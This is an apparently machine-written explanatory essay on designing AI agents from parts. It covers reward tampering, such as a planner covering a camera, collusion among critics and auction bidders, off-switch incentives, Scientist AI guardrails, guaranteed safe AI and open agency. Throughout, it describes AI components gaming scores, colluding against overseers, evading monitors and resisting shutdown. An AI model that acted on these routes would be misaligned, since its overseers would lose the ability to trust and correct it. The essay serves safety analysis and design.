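| Pool with equal weights | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Each part's average value rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because their disagreement about the shelf and the basket moves probability towards the box, which they both prefer. The gain depends on strong agreement on the box. If each had given the box only 50%, with one giving the shelf 30% and the basket 20% and the other doing the reverse, both averages would have fallen.

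Some parts can't be combined in a way that benefits all of them. Lee and colleagues prove that for any number of parts, there are distributions for which every choice of positive weights leaves at least one part worse off. They also prove that a linear pool, which averages the probabilities, can never make one part better off without making another worse off. A part can also gain from joining a group while a smaller part inside it loses, so a designer who has checked that the large parts benefit can't assume that their components do.

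Whether a part gains in this sense doesn't depend on whether it is right. If both parts had favoured leaving the toys on the stairs, the same calculation would show both gaining from a pool that favours the stairs even more. The theorems also take the parts' distributions as given, so they don't cover a part that exaggerates. In the two-outcome example, the part that gives the box 90% could raise the pool's probability for the box from 79% to about 92% by reporting 99%.

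Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", a reported tendency for language models trained to be helpful to become easier to push into the opposite character. They prove that if a benevolent component gains enough weight while the overall distribution stays almost the same, and no component aligned with it loses weight, then an opposed component must gain weight too. This follows almost directly from the requirement that the overall distribution barely change. They also prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different parts, so the existence of a split doesn't show that a network contains such characters. They describe the theory as a baseline, not as a claim about the mechanism inside any particular model.

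### Parts that break the rules

Chen and colleagues assume that an adviser cares only about the payment for its current report and can affect the future only through the chooser's decision. The payment rules can fail if either assumption is false. An adviser that reports more than once may mislead other advisers and then profit by correcting them.

An adviser may also care about the decision itself. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier shows that such an adviser usually has an incentive to misreport, and proposes compensating it for decisions it dislikes. But the designer has to know what the adviser stands to lose. This requirement is the main obstacle to using scores as incentives for a mesa-optimizer with an unknown objective, since it may care about its score only as a means to something else, or only until training ends.

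Now suppose the adviser can secretly break the brush. Under random choice with reweighted scores, breaking it makes the adviser's forecast of 0 for the brush true and cuts its expected loss from 0.2075 to 0.0475. An adviser with a share in the result has no reason to break it, which is an advantage of shares. But the share depends on the result the robot measures. If the adviser can cover the camera with a picture of a clean rug, it can predict a value of 1 and receive 0.5, more than the 0.32 it gets for honest advice.

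In a Nash equilibrium, no part can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but two parts may still gain by colluding. Suppose the best part in one of Chang and colleagues' auctions and its copy both value the right to act at 0.8, and the next part values it at 0.6. If they all bid honestly, the winner pays 0.8 and makes no profit. If the copy bids 0 instead, the winner pays 0.6, and the pair can take turns keeping the extra 0.2. One of the two best parts still acts, but in the version that passes back the second-highest bid, the part that prepared the room receives 0.6 instead of 0.8. That part may then lose its own auction to one whose work was less useful.

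Some mechanisms reduce what parts can gain from an agreement. With the zero-sum scoring that Hudson proposes, two advisers' scores always add up to zero, so they can't both gain by lying. If both claim that the brush never works, each scores 0, the same as for honesty. If one instead reports 0.8, and the chooser follows the more favourable forecast, that adviser's expected score is 0.64. Hudson uses this competition to avoid Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result. But it requires one adviser to depart from the shared lie, and two copies of a network with the same weights and inputs would give the same report.

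More sophisticated parts may also find it easier to cooperate against the designer. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents of their kind can converge on almost any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, including cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Such cooperation helps two agents that would otherwise harm each other, but it is collusion if the designer is relying on them to compete. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish that it is likely.

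It is fairly safe to assume that the parts in Chang and colleagues' experiments stay within the rules, because they can only choose a bid and carry out a fixed operation when they win. The assumption is much less safe for language models that exchange free text or run code, although the models in Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets didn't collude unprompted. A designer could look for collusion by replacing one part with another trained separately for the same job. If the other parts had been colluding with the old one through their bids or reports, the replacement should do unusually well at their expense.

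## Building an agent from aligned parts

An agent can fail even when all its parts follow the rules and never collude. Whether aligned parts make an aligned agent depends on what "aligned" means for a part. People may mean that it meets its specification, shares the whole agent's goal, or does nothing to undermine the other parts.

### Three meanings of an aligned part

Suppose the household robot's world model has to report where each object was when the camera took its latest picture, to within 2 cm. The planner has to choose routes that touch nothing, provided every object is within 5 cm of its reported position. Both parts meet their specifications. But the camera takes a picture every half second, and a cat crossing the room at 60 cm a second can be 32 cm from its reported position by the time the next picture arrives, so the robot runs over the cat's tail. The makers of both parts assumed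 that objects stay still between pictures, but this assumption is in neither specification. Testing each part separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal the mistake.

Now suppose both parts share a goal, a clean house, and get the same payoff. The world model can write its maps in a detailed format, A, or a coarse one, B, and the planner can read either. Each has to pick a format without communicating with the other.

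| | Planner reads A | Planner reads B |
|---|---|---|
| World model writes A | 10 | 0 |
| World model writes B | 0 | 4 |

If both parts use B and one switches alone, the payoff falls from 4 to 0. If p is the chance that the other part uses B, the expected payoff is 4p from using B and 10(1 − p) from using A, so a part should stay with B whenever p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. After a year of coarse maps, each part has strong evidence that the other will use B again. Training that adjusts one part while the other stays fixed can get stuck in the same way.

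A designer who changed both parts at once would get the 10, and so would two parts that could predict each other well enough to switch together. This suggests that parts with a shared goal will work well together if each can model the others and the whole agent. However, the usual reason to divide an agent is that each part can then deal with something smaller than the whole.

The third meaning, doing nothing to undermine the other parts, comes closest to what Demski and Garrabrant want. It isn't enough either, since a part that did nothing would qualify. It is also hard to tell whether a part meets this standard by examining that part alone. Every harmful program runs on harmless transistors, and an inspector who watched each transistor switch on and off would learn almost nothing about the program's purpose. Similarly, whether a planner undermines an evaluator depends on whether the evaluator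 can judge the plans it receives.

### Removing the motive or guarding the camera

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that designers should aim for a unified system that doesn't work against itself. They add that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless its designers have a strong explanation of why it always can.

Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for people and advanced AI. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* requires that AI be designed so that the two never come into conflict. If designers worry that an AI might destroy its off-switch, they should first consider how to make it want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. In the same way, the robot's designers should choose a planner that gains nothing by covering the camera, such as one that scores its present predictions with its present values, before adding a lock to protect the lens.

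The reasoning is that every computation in an AI runs because of something its designers did. If they plan for the AI to search for a way out and find none, the search may consider strategies they never imagined. If there are 100 independent ways to cover the camera, and the designers have a 99% chance of blocking each one, they have a 63% chance of missing at least one. Even if they block them all, the agent wastes computing power on a search that nobody wants to succeed. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator that cools the bread.

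The principle still allows barriers as a fallback. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but its operators don't rely on the shell as a reason to let a meltdown happen.

Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do it once switched off. If its designers make it want an off-switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press the switch. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever its operators want that, it has a reason to influence what the operators want. And if they make it want to shut down after someone presses the switch, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee. By default, a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee includes a search for ways to stay switched on.

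### The case for opposed parts

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler defends the use of opposed parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people can get trustworthy answers from several superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them. A common objection is that such systems would inevitably collude, making their checks on one another worthless. Drexler replies that designers control most of the conditions that make collusion possible. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement of the argument, lists these conditions.

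| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| A plot that can succeed without everyone | A plot that fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
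| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge |

Engineers already have ordinary reasons to choose much of what is in the right-hand column. Answers are better when different systems propose them and others look for faults in them. Fixed models that don't remember earlier questions give more stable results.

Most of the benefit of using several critics depends on how different they are. Suppose nine critics examine a dishonest plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they are independent, the plan gets past all nine about 13% of the time. If they are copies of one network with the same inputs, it gets past them 80% of the time. If the nine are only as effective as two independent critics, as in the study of AI judges that Gupta and Joshi cite, it gets past them 64% of the time.

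More critics also mean more false alarms. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of honest plans, nine independent critics will delay 37% of them. A part of the agent, or a person, then has to decide which objections are sound, and a clever proposer can exploit that judge's weaknesses too.

Sceptics reply that superintelligent systems might be able to collude without communicating. Each could predict what the others would do and cooperate only with those likely to return the favour. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors warn that collusion could arise without anyone programming it, particularly between copies of one AI that share goals. A middle view is that two unconstrained superintelligences would almost certainly collude, but that a large and carefully designed ensemble could prevent collusion.

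Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails to do so doesn't refute him. But a designer still has to find out whether their own arrangement prevents it.

Adding participants can even make things worse. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. A coup needs only some of the circle to join, whereas hiding a flaw from auditors requires every auditor to keep quiet. It therefore makes sense for an agent to have many critics, if a single honest objection is enough to stop a plan, but few parts that can act on their own.

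### When each approach works

These positions partly overlap. Arbital accepts barriers as a fallback, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls further progress on aligning individual systems extraordinarily important. They differ over whether designers can ever rely on opposition between parts.

Relying on one part of an agent to restrain another is a mistake if the second part can search a wide range of actions, the first has to stop it every time, and a single failure is irreversible. For example, a lock on a camera is a poor defence against a planner that can spend a year testing the lock, especially if a different scoring rule would remove the planner's reason to tamper with the camera.

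Opposition between parts is more promising if they compete over something limited, such as a score for finding flaws in a written plan, and the agent can safely do nothing while they disagree. A critic scored this way searches for ways the plan could do harm but can only report them. Opposition may also be the best available option when nobody knows how to give a powerful part the right goal. The drawback is that parts that catch one another's deceptions have to be good at reasoning about deception, and designers might prefer that no part had this skill.

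### A predictor with nothing to gain

A designer can also try to prevent conflict by building the agent so that the part with the most knowledge has no preferences about what happens. Bengio and his co-authors proposed such a design, Scientist AI, in 2025. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. Its inference machine then returns the probability that a possible answer to a question is right, averaged over the theories.

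*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The paper's proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but can only output probabilities. Its training objective has one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained inference machine cannot choose an answer for the effects that answer would have.

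Averaging over theories also reduces the errors that a planner can exploit. Suppose two theories explain the robot's data equally well, but only one implies that a new cleaning fluid ruins wooden floors. Ordinary training may settle on the other theory and give the fluid a 0% chance of doing damage, whereas averaging the two gives 50%. This helps only if at least one plausible theory predicts the damage.

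People can easily reconnect knowledge and choice. The 2025 paper points out that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and carry out each answer. As a guardrail, the paper proposes that Scientist AI itself estimate the risk of harm from a question or answer, and that the system withhold any answer that is too risky.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a more formal argument for the part that answers questions, now called the Predictor. Its training data distinguish between claims and facts. "The label says the fluid is safe for wood" records what someone wrote, while "the fluid is safe for wood" is a statement whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. An Explainer network proposes statements that might account for the data, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. The aim is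 to learn from what people write without learning to imitate them. The paper specifies what sorting text into claims and facts has to achieve, but does not give an algorithm for doing it.

The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means training must not favour a Predictor because of the effects of its released answers. Developers train it on fixed data and may not choose between saved versions by how they performed after release. They also may not let that performance influence how they select later Predictors, a rule that a company competing for customers might find hard to follow.

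The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If there are several answers and each would come true because it was given, like the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, separate code called the scaffold chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect. The Predictor no longer makes that choice, but someone still has to pick good criteria.

The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, so the system would withhold the answer if α were 0.5. But the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor understated harm.

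Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that training produces a Predictor whose answers are dangerous even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, where each group contains all the possible Predictors with the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, since the paper measures neither R nor C.

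The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and few possible patterns of error fit together in this way. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never directly rewards such a pattern.

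The argument for a small R is hard to check. Randomly initialized networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about how many of the good predictors are dangerous. Coordinated errors may also be more common than a count of patterns suggests, because a single hidden objective, such as a mesa-optimizer's, could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern of errors is rare whatever causes it, but they acknowledge that an optimizer hidden in the Predictor's weights remains a concern.

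*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* doesn't claim to solve the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it knows. Bengio argues that the proposed system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, which he considers enough for safety.

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. The last two exclusions matter most to someone building a whole agent, because they leave open whether a safe Predictor remains safe as part of a larger system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, lists agentic extensions as current research and says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

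### Proofs and divided powers

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. An untrusted planner can submit a plan with a proof that, according to the world model, the plan is sufficiently unlikely to violate the specification. The verifier accepts the plan only if the proof is valid.

A valid proof remains valid however clever the planner is. For example, a verifier can calculate an upper bound on the chance that a plan causes harm by dividing the possible situations into groups, calculating a bound for each, and subdividing the groups until the bounds are tight enough. An untrusted network can suggest which group to divide next, because bad suggestions slow the calculation but can't make a bound wrong. This gives the verifier a kind of robustness to relative scale that learned evaluators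 lack.

However, the proof is only about the world model. If the model leaves out the cat, the robot could hit the cat despite having proved that it wouldn't. The specification may also be incomplete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to block actions that are too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the specification. This is safer, but a robot that has to satisfy every plausible meaning of "don't damage anything" may do very little cleaning.

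Drexler's approach, often called an open agency, divides power among many systems and people. In the version described in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, competing systems propose and criticize plans, and people choose among the plans with help from AI advisers. Specialized agents then carry out small steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

| Design | Part | What its makers reward or require | Who or what can influence it |
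|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Explainer and Predictor | Good explanations of fixed data | Whoever chooses the data and starting assumptions |
| Scientist AI | Scaffold and guardrail | Obeying written rules | Its programmers and the Predictor's estimates |
| Guaranteed safe AI | World model | Accuracy | Its builders and their data |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Specification | Describing harm correctly | The people who write it |
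| Guaranteed safe AI | Planner | Useful plans with valid proofs | Its training, the world model and the specification |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Verifier | Accepting only valid proofs | Its programmers |
| Open agency | Proposers and critics | Good plans, or real faults in them | The people and systems that judge them |
| Open agency | People who choose | Their own judgement | Proposers, critics and advisers |
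| Open agency | Agents that carry out steps | Reliable work within budget | The people who set their tasks |
| Open agency | Overseers | Accurate reports | The agents they monitor, which may hide problems |

Scientist AI is designed to give its predictor no stake in what happens, but its guardrail shares the predictor's mistakes. Guaranteed safe AI stops the planner from fooling the verifier with an invalid proof, but the planner can still exploit gaps in the world model and the specification. An open agency prevents any one system from proposing, approving and carrying out a plan by itself. But people evaluate the plans, and proposers that compete for their approval may learn to be persuasive. Critics help only if people can judge whether a convincing criticism is sound.

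### Can knowledge and goals come apart?

All these designs assume that at least some knowledge or skill can be kept separate from goals. LawZero holds that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that enough intelligence can easily lead to both goals and ways to act.

Planning can be separated to some extent from wanting the outcome. A route planner on a phone can plan a trip without any goal of going anywhere, and a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything. In both cases, though, someone else has set the problem.

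Deciding what to learn is harder to separate from goals. Suppose the robot has one minute to look around before it starts cleaning. Looking under the sofa will help, but counting the books won't. A world model without goals has no basis for choosing the sofa, and one designed to gather as much new information as possible might point the camera at the television. If the planner controls the camera instead, the planner's goals determine what the world model learns, and the planner may avoid looking where there is dirt.

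Parts that share information about what matters, or that are trained together, will therefore probably work better than parts built separately and then connected. Nobody knows how large this advantage would be in very capable systems. If it is large, developers will be under pressure to merge the parts again.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted agent.

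### Contracts between parts

Engineers who build systems from separately designed parts often use assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a part assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A part meets its contract if its guarantees hold whenever its assumptions do. Two parts fit together if their guarantees, along with known facts about the surroundings, ensure that each part's assumptions are true.

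This would have exposed the problem with the cat. The planner assumes that each object is within 5 cm of its reported position. The world model guarantees only that the report was accurate to 2 cm when the camera took the picture. If an object moves at speed v and the picture is at most t seconds old, the parts fit together when

2 + v t ≤ 5

With a picture every half second, this holds for objects that move at up to 6 cm a second, which is enough for furniture but not for cats. With 20 pictures a second, the limit rises to 60 cm a second, which is just enough for this cat.

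Contracts can fail if they depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the world model's contract requires it to write detailed maps if the planner reads them, and the planner's contract requires it to read detailed maps if the world model writes them. Both contracts are satisfied even if the two parts use coarse maps forever. Designers can break the circle by having the world model write the first detailed map unconditionally. If each contract then requires its part to use detailed maps whenever the other part did so at the step before, every later map will be detailed too.

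A planner and an evaluator need a different kind of contract, because the evaluator's guarantee is usually statistical. Suppose it misjudges at most one plan in 1,000 if the plans come from the same mix as those in its tests. A planner that searches for high scores changes that mix, so the evaluator's guarantee no longer applies, even though the planner has met all of its own. The designer could therefore require the planner to stay close to the tested mix, which it can do by quantilizing.

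Contracts also help define undermining as one part making another's assumptions false. This can happen through the outside world, for instance if the robot bumps a table and knocks its charging station out of place. For trained networks, designers can rarely prove that a guarantee will hold. They can instead monitor the assumptions while the agent runs and have it stop if one fails, but the planner may learn to exploit the monitor, just as it can find plans that pass a consistency check.

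A designer can ask the following about any division of an agent into parts:

- What does each part assume about its inputs, and which part is responsible for keeping that assumption true?
- Can a part raise its score by changing something other than the work, such as a sensor, another part, or the event it is predicting?
- If one part became a hundred times more capable, which other part would fail first?
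- Do the parts that check a plan share data, weights or inputs with the part that proposed it?
- Which part decides what the agent observes and learns from?
- What does the agent do while its parts disagree, and is that safe?
- If every part did its own job perfectly, would the owner get what they wanted?
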